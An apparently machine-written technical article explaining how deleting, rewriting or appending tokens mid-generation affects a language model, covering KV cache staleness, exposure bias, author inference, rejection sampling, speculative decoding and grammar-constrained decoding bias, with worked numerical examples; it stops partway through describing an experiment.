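# What happens when a language model's own earlier tokens are deleted or edited during generation

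## How a model generates text, and what an edit changes

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which can be a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. It bases each prediction on its context, which is all the tokens available to it at that moment: the user's request, any documents or search results that software has added, and everything the model has written so far. Each new token is added to the context before the model predicts the next one.

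In the simplest use of a language model, the context only grows, but earlier text can also be changed or removed. A user may go back and edit a line of an answer. Agents, which are language models that work through long tasks by calling tools such as a search engine, accumulate text that goes out of date, and the software around them deletes some of it. *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions observations that newer ones supersede and branches of reasoning that the agent has abandoned. After such an edit, the model continues from a text that it did not write in that form, and sometimes from stored intermediate results that belong to the old version. The effect depends on how the model uses earlier tokens to produce the next one.

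### From probabilities to text

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. Multiplied together, these probabilities yield the probability of a whole text x of n tokens:

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation is a rule of probability that holds for any text, and the model estimates each factor. If the context ends in "17 + 25 =", a model might give the token "42" a probability of 0.97 and spread the remaining 0.03 over thousands of other tokens. The software around the model then either picks the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which will occasionally produce a wrong answer. Every later factor is conditioned on the chosen token, and ordinary generation has no step for revising it.

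The factors also don't depend on where the earlier tokens came from. A figure the model wrote enters the calculation in the same way as one the user typed. Chat products mark whose turn it is, but those marks are also tokens, and software can write them too. Anyone who controls the text can therefore edit it and have the model generate the next token from the edited version.

Developers train a model on a huge collection of finished texts. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the true tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions. If a training text reads "42 + 38 = 80" and the model's best guess for the last number is 70, training penalizes the error, but the next prediction still starts from the true 80. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) contrasts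 this with generation, where the model predicts from its own earlier output. Researchers call this difference exposure bias, and *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) gives it as a reason why models may behave inconsistently when they continue from their own output.

### Attention and the cache

The usual design for a language model is the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, the token at position i receives three further vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The query works like a search term, the key like a label to match it against, and the value is the content behind the label. The layer compares the query at position i with the key at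 each position j, turns the comparisons into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₜ exp(qᵢ · kₜ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the weights for each position add up to 1. Both sums run only over positions 1 to i, which makes the attention causal, meaning that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In practice, the software sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

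In causal attention, a token's vectors don't depend on later tokens, so adding text at the end leaves the vectors of earlier tokens unchanged. Changing text in the middle affects every token that follows. In the first layer, a token's key and value come only from the token itself and its position, but the layer's output mixes in the values of earlier tokens. The second layer builds its keys and values from that mixture, and the mixing continues through dozens of layers. As Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, all the other parts of a transformer act on each position separately, so attention is the only path by which one token influences another.

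Since earlier keys and values stay the same as the text grows, the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The model first processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache with its keys and values. It then generates one token at a time, computing one new key and one new value per layer at each step and reading the rest from memory. The cache is large. Kwon and colleagues calculate that OPT, an older model with 13 billion parameters, needs 800 kilobytes for a single token (two vectors of 5,120 numbers in each of 40 layers, at two bytes a number), or 1.6 gigabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens.

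A cached entry therefore holds information about a word's context as well as the word itself. In the sentence "add 46 to that", the keys and values for "that" can include information about the number it refers to. The same word after a different number would have different entries.

The model also needs separate information about each token's position, because the weighted average within a layer is the same whatever order the earlier tokens are in. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes the rotary embedding as the most common way to provide this information in standard forms of attention. Su, Lu and colleagues proposed the method in *RoFormer* (2021). It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the angle is 10 degrees per position,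 a query at position 9 turns by 90 degrees and a key at position 4 by 40, a difference of 50. If both tokens move a hundred places along, the difference is still 50. Position therefore affects the comparison of query and key only through the distance between the two tokens.

Each pair has its own step, θᵢ = 10000^(−2(i−1)/d), so some arrows turn quickly and reflect small distances, while others turn very slowly and reflect large ones. The rotation changes neither the lengths of the vectors nor the values. But a cached key normally includes this rotation, which ties it to the position the token had when the model computed the key.

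### Four operations on one sum

Suppose a user asks a model to add 17, 25, 38 and 46, and the model has written four lines:

1. I will take the numbers in order.
2. 17 + 25 = 42.
3. 42 + 38 = 70.
4. Now add the last number, 46, to that.

Line 3 should give 80, and the right total is 126. Somebody, or something, spots the mistake before line 5 exists.

In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write such a context as x = p ⊕ e ⊕ s, where ⊕ means "joined to". The prefix p is the text before the edit, here the request and lines 1 and 2. The edited span e is line 3, and the suffix s is the retained text after it, line 4. The table compares each operation with an unedited run, in which the model saw the lines now before each line when it wrote that line, and computed its cached states from exactly those lines.

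| Operation | What the model reads next | Does the text differ from an unedited run? | Do the cached states differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting back the end | Lines 1 and 2 | No | No |
| Deleting from the middle, without recomputation | Lines 1, 2 and 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Deleting from the middle, with recomputation | Lines 1, 2 and 4 | Yes | No |
| Rewriting in place, without recomputation | Lines 1 and 2, a new line 3, line 4 | Yes, though only slightly here | Yes |
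| Rewriting in place, with recomputation | Lines 1 and 2, a new line 3, line 4 | Yes, though only slightly here | No |
| Appending a correction | Lines 1 to 4 and the correction | Only if someone else writes it into the model's own turn | No |

Cutting back removes lines 3 and 4 together with their keys and values, leaving no suffix, and the model generates again from the end of line 2. The model wrote the prefix p itself, and the cached states of p cannot have depended on anything later, so the model resumes from the same state it was in when it first finished line 2. However, if a checker keeps rejecting third lines until one passes, the accepted line may be one the model would seldom have written.

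Deleting only line 3, by contrast, leaves "17 + 25 = 42. Now add the last number, 46, to that." The text reads smoothly but is wrong because it omits 38, and a model that follows it will get 88. The model chose line 4 from the probabilities P(s | p, e), but after the deletion P(s | p) applies. With 38 still to add, the model would have been very unlikely to call 46 the last number.

A deleted line can still affect later tokens through the cache. Li and colleagues explain that a new token can attend directly to the cached states of the deleted text e, or to those of the later text s, which the model computed with e in context. Removing the entries for line 3 blocks only the direct route. The entries for line 4 are now stale, meaning they were computed from a context that no longer exists, and they may still carry the 70. A model that relied on them would compute 70 + 46 and answer 116, although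 the remaining text leads to 88.

Deleting line 3 also moves line 4. If line 3 took up eight tokens, every token of line 4 is now eight places earlier, but its cached keys are still rotated for the old position. The software can easily correct this by rotating each old key back eight steps, because a rotation by a followed by a rotation by b equals a rotation by a + b. *Leyline* (Ma, Eitzinger and Köstler, 2026) uses this rule in a system for editing caches. But as Yu and colleagues put it, the correction repairs the suffix's "coordinates, but not its computational history".

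To repair the history as well, the software keeps the cache of p and runs the model again over s, which is called recomputation. Afterwards every cached state matches the current text and the 70 is gone, though the 38 is still missing. The amount of computation depends on how much text follows the edit. Each token of s must attend to all of p and to the part of s before it, which takes about |s| · (|p| + |s|) comparisons for each layer and attention head. Deleting one short line near the start of a long text can therefore mean processing almost the whole text again, which is why anyone considers skipping recomputation. Ma and colleagues let the party that orders the edit choose between two modes. The first keeps the cached states of s and corrects only their positions, so the old text still influences the output, which they accept. The second recomputes, for cases such as sensitive data or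 a tool error that would mislead the agent.

Rewriting in place replaces the old line with a new span, "42 + 38 = 80." The software computes new keys and values for this span, which are valid because they depend only on p. If the old and new lines have the same number of tokens, later tokens keep their positions. The text is now correct and leads to 126. The wording of line 4 hasn't changed, but unless its states are recomputed, they still date from when line 3 gave 70. If line 4 had instead read "70 + 46 = 116", the rewritten text would contradict itself, and recomputing the states would make them match the text without removing the contradiction.

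The last operation adds a correction after line 4 without deleting anything, such as "Correction: 42 + 38 = 80, so line 3 is wrong." Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, calls such an addition an erratum. The whole cache remains valid because the earlier tokens are unchanged, but the model can still read the mistake. If the model writes the correction itself, the run is unedited, and if the user sends it as a message, it is ordinary conversation. The correction is inserted assistant text only when someone else places it in the model's own turn, where the model will read it as its own although it might never have written it.

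A user or client program, the serving software, and the model can each start these operations, but they differ in what they can change. A user with a chat window, or a program that sends messages to a model over the internet, can change only the text. The service then normally reuses its stored states up to the first changed token and recomputes the rest, so the cache matches the text. Ma and colleagues report that the software running agents in production does the same after each edit, and they list a function in Anthropic's interface that clears old tool results this way. The serving software holds the cache, so it can skip the recomputation. The model can only produce tokens, so to delete something it must write a command that names the span, and software must carry it out.

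### Text mismatch and state mismatch

An edit can therefore cause two kinds of mismatch. Text mismatch means that the edited text is unlike the sequences the model was trained to continue. State mismatch means that the model computed the cached states of the retained text while the old tokens were still visible.

Text mismatch is visible in the text, at least in principle, and is a matter of degree. Finished texts written by people also skip steps and contradict themselves, so training data includes some examples of it. State mismatch isn't visible in the text. Two contexts can contain identical tokens and still give different probabilities for the next one, because the stored keys and values in one of them were computed from text that has since changed. The formula P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) then no longer describes what the software computes. Ordinary training includes no examples of state mismatch,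 since the model always computes its keys and values from the current text. Full recomputation removes a state mismatch completely, using a known amount of extra computation, but doesn't fix a text mismatch.

The effect of an edit also depends on who wrote the deleted text. When a retrieved document is removed from a prompt, the remaining text is usually something a user could have sent, and only the states after the gap are stale. When the deleted passage is the model's own reasoning, the model wrote the following lines because of it, so the remaining text may be a problem too. Much of the work on caches, including that of Li and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues, concerns retrieved passages and other material that the model had read. Its results therefore apply directly to state mismatch, but much less to what happens when a model loses part of its own writing.

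## Why edited text can differ from what the model was trained on

Full recomputation after an edit removes the state mismatch, so any remaining effect comes from the text. The theory of text mismatch began with work on exposure bias, which affects even unedited text. Several groups have tried to estimate how much harm exposure bias does.

### How errors build up

Much of the theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded choices. A program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver mostly sees views from the middle of the lane. If it drifts towards the edge of the road, its camera shows scenes that aren't in the recordings, and it is more likely to steer wrongly again. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, showed that teacher forcing is a form of imitation learning. The context is the situation,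 the next token is the choice, and the training texts are the recordings.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. Suppose the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each step, in situations that the expert reached. If errors had no consequences, the learner would make Tε of them in T steps. But the first error can come at any of the T steps, and in the worst case the learner then gets every remaining step wrong. With J for the total expected cost, and a cost between 0 and 1 per step, this gives:

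J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, there could be as many as 10 extra errors instead of 0.1. Some tasks come close to this maximum. For one sequence-prediction problem, Ross and colleagues quote a formula that gives about 4.7 expected errors with the same numbers. The formula fits a task such as recording whether a running count is odd or even, where one mistake makes every later entry wrong until a second mistake cancels it.

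The bound is pessimistic because ε covers only the expert's situations and so doesn't limit the learner's errors anywhere else. Ross and colleagues also prove a milder bound of uTε, which applies when ε covers the situations the learner reaches. Here u is the most that one wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. Written text often allows such a recovery because a later sentence can correct an earlier one. Training methods such as SequenceMatch also add a delete action for this purpose. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) instead assumes, in its analysis of compounding errors, that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

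Later theory has narrowed the conditions under which errors must compound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves guarantees for the logarithmic loss that language models train on. These guarantees don't worsen with length, provided the total reward has a fixed range and the class of models includes one that behaves exactly like the expert. No real model reproduces the distribution of human writing exactly, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that this mismatch can make errors compound again. In some of its cases, the best model in the class has a small, fixed error over whole sequences, but next-token training picks a model whose error grows with length. Since theory allows both outcomes, how quickly errors build up in a particular model has to be measured.

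In an early measurement, Arora and colleagues compared the error of the smallest GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, on its own text with its error after human-written prefixes. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and let it continue to a total length of up to 512. A version fine-tuned on similar passages stood in for the true author. The error was 61% higher on the model's own text when it always took the most probable token (greedy decoding), and 70% higher with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and picks the best. When the model drew tokens at random from its probabilities, the error was 25 to 49% higher, depending on the settings. Errors did build up, but far more slowly than in the quadratic worst case, where the error would be about 51,000% higher for 512 tokens.

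*DistillLens* (2026) applies this measure to small models trained to copy larger ones, a process called distillation. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that the gap between a distilled model's error on reference prefixes and its error on its own prefixes widens with length. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared the predictions that Qwen3-4B, a small model, made within its own reasoning traces with those it made within a larger teacher's traces. The two sets of predictions differed more as the traces got longer. However, traces with different content would lead to different predictions anyway, so this result alone doesn't show that the small model was doing worse.

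The same study found that the larger model assigned lower probabilities to the smaller model's tokens than the smaller model did, and that its predictions shifted further as more of that text accumulated. A stronger model that takes over a weaker one's half-finished text is therefore also continuing from unfamiliar material. Wang and colleagues argue that replacing single tokens doesn't solve this, because forced replacements break the text's coherence.

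### What a deletion does to the suffix

Deleting a span from the middle changes the probability of the suffix from P(s | p, e) to P(s | p), and the rules of probability give the exact size of the change. By the definition of conditional probability, P(s | p, e) = P(e, s | p) / P(e | p). Taking logarithms and subtracting log P(s | p) gives:

log P(s | p, e) − log P(s | p) = log [ P(e, s | p) / ( P(e | p) · P(s | p) ) ]

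The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information of e and s, given p. It compares how likely the two passages are to occur together with how likely that would be if they were independent. If e and s are independent given p, the result is zero and deleting e does not make s less likely.

Suppose the deleted line is "x = 7" and the suffix is "so 3x = 21". The model gives the suffix a probability of 0.5 with the line present and 0.001 without it. The loss is ln(0.5 / 0.001) = ln 500, or about 6.2 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

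The formula is symmetric in e and s, so the suffix makes the missing line more likely by the same factor of 500. If the prefix alone gives "x = 7" a probability of 0.001, the suffix raises it to 0.5. A large loss therefore means the remaining text contains strong clues to what is missing.

On average, deleting lines from a model's own text lowers the log-probability of the rest or leaves it unchanged. If the model drew the suffix from P(s | p, e), the expected drop is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(s | p, e) and P(s | p), which is never negative. A single deletion can still make the remaining text more likely. If a stray remark had made the next line ten times less likely, deleting it would raise that line's log-probability by 2.3 nats.

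Rewriting the span as e′ changes the log-probability of the suffix by log P(s | p, e′) − log P(s | p, e). In the addition example, "Now add the last number, 46, to that" is about as likely after a corrected line 3 as after the wrong one, so the change is close to zero.

### Why unlikely text can still lead to a good answer

A loss of 6.2 nats measures how surprising the suffix has become, but the quality of the answer depends on what the model writes after the suffix. For an answer a, the relevant comparison is between P(a | p, e, s) and P(a | p, s). The second equals P(s, a | p) / P(s | p). An unlikely suffix makes both the numerator and the denominator small, but it needn't change their ratio. For example, after "so 3x = 21" the model can still work out that 3x + 1 is 22. Any long, specific text has a tiny probability, including most questions people ask.

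Likely text can also lead to a bad answer, as in the addition example once line 3 is removed. The main danger of an unlikely context is that the model trained on too few similar texts, so its estimates may be poor. The formula can't show whether they are.

In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a change similar to an edit in the middle of a text. They replaced 32 tokens of a human text with GPT-2-medium's own continuation, then resumed the original text. The loss (negative log-probability) on the first human token after the replacement rose by 8.7 nats when the model had sampled its 32 tokens and by 9.6 when it had generated them greedily. It rose by only 6.4 nats when the 32 tokens were random.

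The random tokens were much less likely as text, with an average loss of 13.6 nats each compared with 1.2 to 3.5 for the model's own tokens, but they disturbed the next prediction less. This may be because a fluent passage makes one particular continuation likely, while random tokens don't favor any. The ordering was the same in a second small model, SmolLM2-135M. The test covers only one token after the join, so it doesn't measure how quickly either disturbance fades.

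In their main experiment, Yuan and colleagues separated each token's two roles in training, as a target the model learns to predict and as context for later predictions. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in a training text, either with random tokens or with plausible wrong words from a small language model. They placed the replacements only among the targets, only in the context, or in both, and tested the trained models on clean text. The plausible words did less damage than the random tokens when used as targets, but more when used as context. This reversal also appeared in SmolLM2 models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and in continued training of Qwen3.

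In a further test, replacements that fit the preceding text better did slightly less damage as context if they also suited the following text, and more damage if they didn't. These results come from training on altered text, so they apply only indirectly to a model that has already been trained and is reading an edited context. They do suggest a risk in rewriting text in place, because a model that generates a new line from the preceding text alone produces words that fit that text but may not fit what follows.

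Yuan and colleagues also tried to limit the damage from plausible but wrong words whose positions were known. Leaving those words out of the training targets undid none of the damage. Adding a mark to the input, so that later predictions could reflect the words' unreliability, undid about 40% of it.

### Tokens as evidence about an author

The people who write training texts have knowledge, habits and intentions that they don't write down. To predict the text well, a model has to infer some of these from the words. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) argues that this inference goes wrong when the model itself wrote some of the words.

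In one example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, and a model learns from recordings of the expert's choices. In those recordings, opening box 1 is perfect evidence that the prize is in box 1. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as if the expert had made it, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is still one half.

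The remedy in theory is to treat the choice as an intervention, an event that something other than the usual cause has brought about. Let θ stand for everything about the author that the text doesn't reveal. After three words, ordinary conditioning gives:

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(θ)

If the model or an editor supplied x₂, the correct calculation drops the factor for that word:

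P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(θ)

After an edit, the word x₂ should still affect how the model reads x₃, but it should no longer count as evidence about the author. An ordinary language model still treats it as evidence, because it has no separate input showing who supplied each token.

Treating an inserted error as evidence about the author can greatly change the expected error rate. Suppose a text comes either from a careful author, who gets 1% of lines wrong, or from a careless one, who gets 40% wrong. The prior probabilities are 0.9 for the careful author and 0.1 for the careless one, so the expected error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. Someone then inserts one wrong line. Treating that line as evidence raises the probability of the careless author to (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.82, and the expected error rate for the next line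 to about 33%. If the line is instead treated as an intervention, the two figures stay at 0.1 and 4.9%.

| What the model reads | Probability of the careless author | Expected error rate of the next line |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 4.9% |
| One wrong line | 0.82 | 33% |
| One wrong line, then three correct ones | 0.50 | 20% |
| The three correct lines only | 0.02 | 1.9% |

The last two rows show what happens when somebody deletes the incorrect line from a longer text. If the line was planted, the deletion leads to the right conclusion, because only the three correct lines were evidence. If the author really wrote it, the deletion hides real evidence, and the estimated error rate falls from 20% to 1.9%. For example, if an agent's software deletes one bad reading from an unreliable tool, the remaining readings look more trustworthy than they are. By the argument of Ortega and colleagues,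 an error in the model's own reasoning isn't evidence about the outside world. But it may be a sign that the problem is hard for this model, and deleting the error removes that sign.

These figures depend on the model being able to recognize an error. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) describes a test on obscure facts that the models didn't know. Replacing a wrong fact in an answer cut the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%, with no detectable difference between true and false replacements. A planted error also has less effect when the rest of the text gives strong evidence about its author. After twenty correct lines, one wrong line would leave the probability that the author is careless at only about 0.02%. Ortega and colleagues make the same point in general terms and expect the effect to be negligible in many practical settings.

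A model that treats its own choices as evidence can keep repeating a mistake when it has little other information. Ortega and colleagues simulated a player choosing among five slot machines over twenty rounds, using a model of an expert who knew which machine was best. In one run, the model treated its own choices as evidence and picked machine 3 nineteen times, although that machine paid out only five times and machine 1 was the best. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it had mostly settled on machine 1 by the end in all three runs shown in the paper.

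This problem is separate from exposure bias. A model that had learned the expert's behavior perfectly would have no exposure bias, but Ortega and colleagues point out that it would still make the mistaken inference, however powerful it was and however much data it had. The inference is harmless in a story, where a model that happens to start with a careless narrator should carry on with one. It causes errors when the words refer to something outside the text, such as which box holds the prize.

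### Whether a model's own text is easier to continue

So far, a model's own output has appeared mainly as a source of drift. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that it can also help. In a simplified form of their account, a model that has read a context I favors a whole response r according to:

P(r | I) ∝ P(I | r) · P(r)

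A prompt written by a person differs slightly from the language the model produces, so it fits many possible responses, and the general prior P(r) has a strong influence at first. As the model adds its own text, the context becomes closer to the model's own language and fits fewer responses, and the implied plan shifts before settling.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each used greedy decoding to write lists of 60 guesses at people's heights. The researchers tried to predict each number from the model's internal vectors eight tokens earlier. As the lists grew, the share of the variation they could predict rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen. But greedy decoding tends to produce repetition, and repetitive lists are easy to predict, so part of the rise may come from repetition rather than planning.

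The second experiment compared outside text with the model's own more directly. Each model read 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve, added 64 of its own, and then started again with only its own 64 as context. When the true average was 10, Llama's first new number averaged −1.9 after the outside numbers and 9.4 after its own. But Yan and colleagues tried seven averages, and using its own numbers brought Llama significantly closer to the true value in only three and took it significantly further away in two. Qwen showed no significant difference in any. If the account is right, deleting a model's own text, or having a person reword it, would make the context less familiar even when no information is lost. These experiments support that only weakly, since they used lists of numbers and included no deletions.

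An edited text can be compared with human writing or with the model's own output, and the results may differ because a model can find its own text easy to continue even as that text drifts away from human writing. Developers also train some models on their own output, which brings the two closer together. By either standard, an edit can make a context more or less familiar to the model. When Arora and colleagues used greedy decoding, GPT-2 repeatedly produced the same sentence about a naval blockade. Deleting the copies would leave something much closer to an ordinary encyclopedia article. Wang and colleagues use a similar improvement in their training method. When a small model's reasoning goes wrong, they cut it back to the last step to which the larger model assigned a high probability, so that the larger model continues from text it can handle. Removing a planted error also restores a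 more accurate picture of the author. Deleting a line that the suffix relies on, or inserting a fluent one that doesn't fit it, makes the text less like anything the model learned to continue.

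## Cutting back the end and sampling again

Deleting only the most recent tokens leaves no tokens after the cut, so it causes neither of the two mismatches. But a checker usually decides what to delete, and depending on how far back the software goes after each rejection, the accepted texts can appear in very different proportions from those the model would give them.

### Going back in different kinds of model

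With ordinary attention, cutting back takes almost no work. *ReplaySSM*, a post on Tri Dao's blog, describes how the software moves a pointer in the KV cache to an earlier position and stops using the entries beyond it. Recurrent models have no such list of entries. They compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size and overwrite it at every token. A post from PyTorch gives the simplest form of the update:

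Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

In basic linear attention, each token adds the product of its value and key vectors to a running matrix. The software can't recover the earlier matrix from the current one alone, just as someone who knows only that four numbers add up to 126 can't tell what the total was before the last one. Real updates are more complicated than this sum, and the software can't reverse them once it has discarded the inputs.

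Software for these models therefore saves copies of the state. *Marconi Prefix Caching for the Era of Hybrid LLMs* discusses checkpoints at regular intervals, such as every 256 tokens. If the retained text ends at token 1,000, the software can load the copy from token 768 and rerun the model on the next 232 tokens. More frequent checkpoints shorten this recomputation but use more memory. SGLang, a program for serving language models, may also reject a short draft at any token, so according to PyTorch it gives each drafted token its own copy of the state.

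Hybrid models combine several kinds of layer, and LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) explains when the cached state of each kind can be reused. Full-attention entries stay usable over the whole retained text. Sliding-window layers, which read only a fixed number of recent tokens, need only the entries in the last window. A recurrent state is usable only at the exact position of a checkpoint. SGLang stores such checkpoints for Qwen3.8, a current hybrid model (LMSYS, separate post, 2026).

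### How far back a sampler must go

Suppose a model's first token is A or B, with probability 0.5 each, and a checker rejects the second token with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. Out of 1,000 two-token texts, 500 start with A, of which 50 pass, and 500 start with B, of which 450 pass. A therefore starts 50 of the 500 acceptable texts, or 10%. If the software discards each rejected text and starts again from the beginning, A starts 10% of the accepted texts, which is the correct conditional distribution. If it keeps the first token and redraws only the second until one passes, A starts 50% of the accepted texts.

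The same calculation works for longer texts. Let Φ(x) be the probability that the model, continuing from the partial text x, produces an acceptable result. Among acceptable texts, the share that begins with x should be:

P(x | acceptable) = P(x) · Φ(x) / Φ(start)

A sampler that never deletes any of x produces x with its original probability P(x), so x appears Φ(start) / Φ(x) times as often as it should. For token A, this is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Cutting back to a fixed point is therefore exact only if every text the model could have written up to that point has the same chance of success. For example, a model might start a sum by choosing between two methods, one of which usually fails. If the sampler redraws only the last line, the accepted answers will use the bad method as often as the model first chose it.

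Starting again from the beginning is always correct, but it can take a very long time. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that the number of attempts has no guaranteed limit. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) shows how fast this number grows with the length of the text when every token has some chance of being an error. If that chance is 1%, a text of 200 tokens needs about 7 attempts on average, and a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 23,000.

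### Speculative decoding

One widely used method rejects tokens all the time without changing the model's distribution. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one by one. *ReplaySSM* lists Nemotron-3, Gemma4 and Qwen3.5 among the models that use it, so cutting back is a routine part of serving. Let P(x) be the target model's probability for a token x at some position, and Q(x) the draft model's. As *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes it, each round has these steps:

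1. The draft model writes a few tokens.
2. The target model computes its own probabilities at all of those positions in a single pass.
3. Going from left to right, the software accepts each drafted token x with probability min(1, P(x) / Q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, the software discards that token and all the drafted tokens after it. It draws a replacement from the positive part of P − Q, rescaled to add up to 1.
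5. If every drafted token passes, the software draws one more token from the target model.

Suppose the target model gives "cat" 0.5, "dog" 0.3 and "fish" 0.2, and the draft model gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The draft model proposes "cat" too often, so the software accepts it with probability 0.5 / 0.7, and "cat" appears 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 50% of the time. The software always accepts the other two, so it rejects 20% of all proposals. The positive part of P − Q is 0.1 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fish", so each replaces half of the rejected tokens. This gives "dog" 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and "fish" 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which match the target model's probabilities.

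*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proves that each token follows the target model's distribution P, whatever the draft model's distribution Q. The probability that a token x is drafted and accepted is min(P(x), Q(x)), and the probability that x replaces a rejected token is P(x) − min(P(x), Q(x)). The two add up to P(x). This holds whatever the earlier tokens are, so a rejection is no reason to go back and change them.

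The exact result depends on the replacement rule. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a simpler version, also widely used, draws the replacement from P itself. In the example, "cat" would then also replace half of the rejected tokens, so it would appear 60% of the time instead of 50%.

### Output that has to follow a grammar

Programs often need a model's output in a strict format, such as JSON or valid code. Grammar-constrained decoding gives zero probability to every next token that can't lead to valid output and rescales the rest. It deletes nothing, but the result is the same as redrawing the last token until it fits, so it has the same bias as local rejection.

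Park, Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) with a grammar that allows only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit binary strings that start with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out the case where all 17 strings are equally likely under the model. The string 00000 should appear one time in 17, but it appears half the time because a first digit of 0 leaves no other valid ending. Park and colleagues also asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string that ends with 1. It produced one about 90% of the time without the grammar constraint and 30% of the time with it.

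The exact remedy is to multiply each token's probability by Φ, the chance that the model would go on to complete a valid string. Ordinary masking in effect sets Φ to 1 for every allowed token. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with the same values and refines them by sampling repeatedly. It generates a complete output, records how much probability went to invalid tokens at each step, lowers its estimates of Φ along that path, and then starts again. After it generates 00000 once, its estimate of Φ for a first digit of 0 drops to nearly zero. With enough samples, the estimates converge to the true values.

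In practice the convergence can be slow. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with Mistral-7B. On the two kinds of programming task, ASAp came considerably closer than masking to the model's own distribution, but on some problems it had barely improved by the end. Coming closer also didn't always produce more correct programs, because the model's own distribution doesn't always favor them. On one problem, 1,588 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking, while on another ASAp produced 69 correct samples and masking produced 363.

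Speculative decoding doesn't remove the bias either. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that applying the usual rejection rule to masked probabilities reproduces the masked distribution exactly, including its bias. The paper measures the error as total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. For Qwen3-8B writing strings of 16 balanced brackets, the distance was 0.996. This is an extreme case, since without a mask the model would produce a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. For JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68.

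Exact values of Φ would correct the error completely, but Nie and colleagues show that computing them is intractable for grammars in general. In another bracket experiment, looking one token ahead reduced the distance only from 0.418 to 0.359. An exact calculation, which is possible for this simple grammar, reduced it to 0.014.

### Between the last token and the beginning

Melcer and colleagues point out that masking and ASAp are the two extremes of one procedure. After an error, masking goes back one token and ASAp goes back to the start. Their method, AprAD, usually stops in between. It removes the failed text from the model's distribution, which slightly changes the probabilities of the tokens leading up to the error. It then applies the acceptance test from speculative decoding to the failed text, token by token, with the old probabilities as the draft and the new ones as the target.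 Most early tokens pass because their probabilities have hardly changed.

If a model writes two tokens, each A or B with equal probability, and a rule forbids AA, the string AB should make up a third of the outputs. Masking produces AB half the time, and working through AprAD's steps gives about 42%. AprAD isn't exact because it runs the test only after finding an error.

Melcer and colleagues tested the methods by asking Mistral-7B, in 25 prompts, to write without a particular vowel. Four AI researchers rated the outputs without knowing which method produced them.

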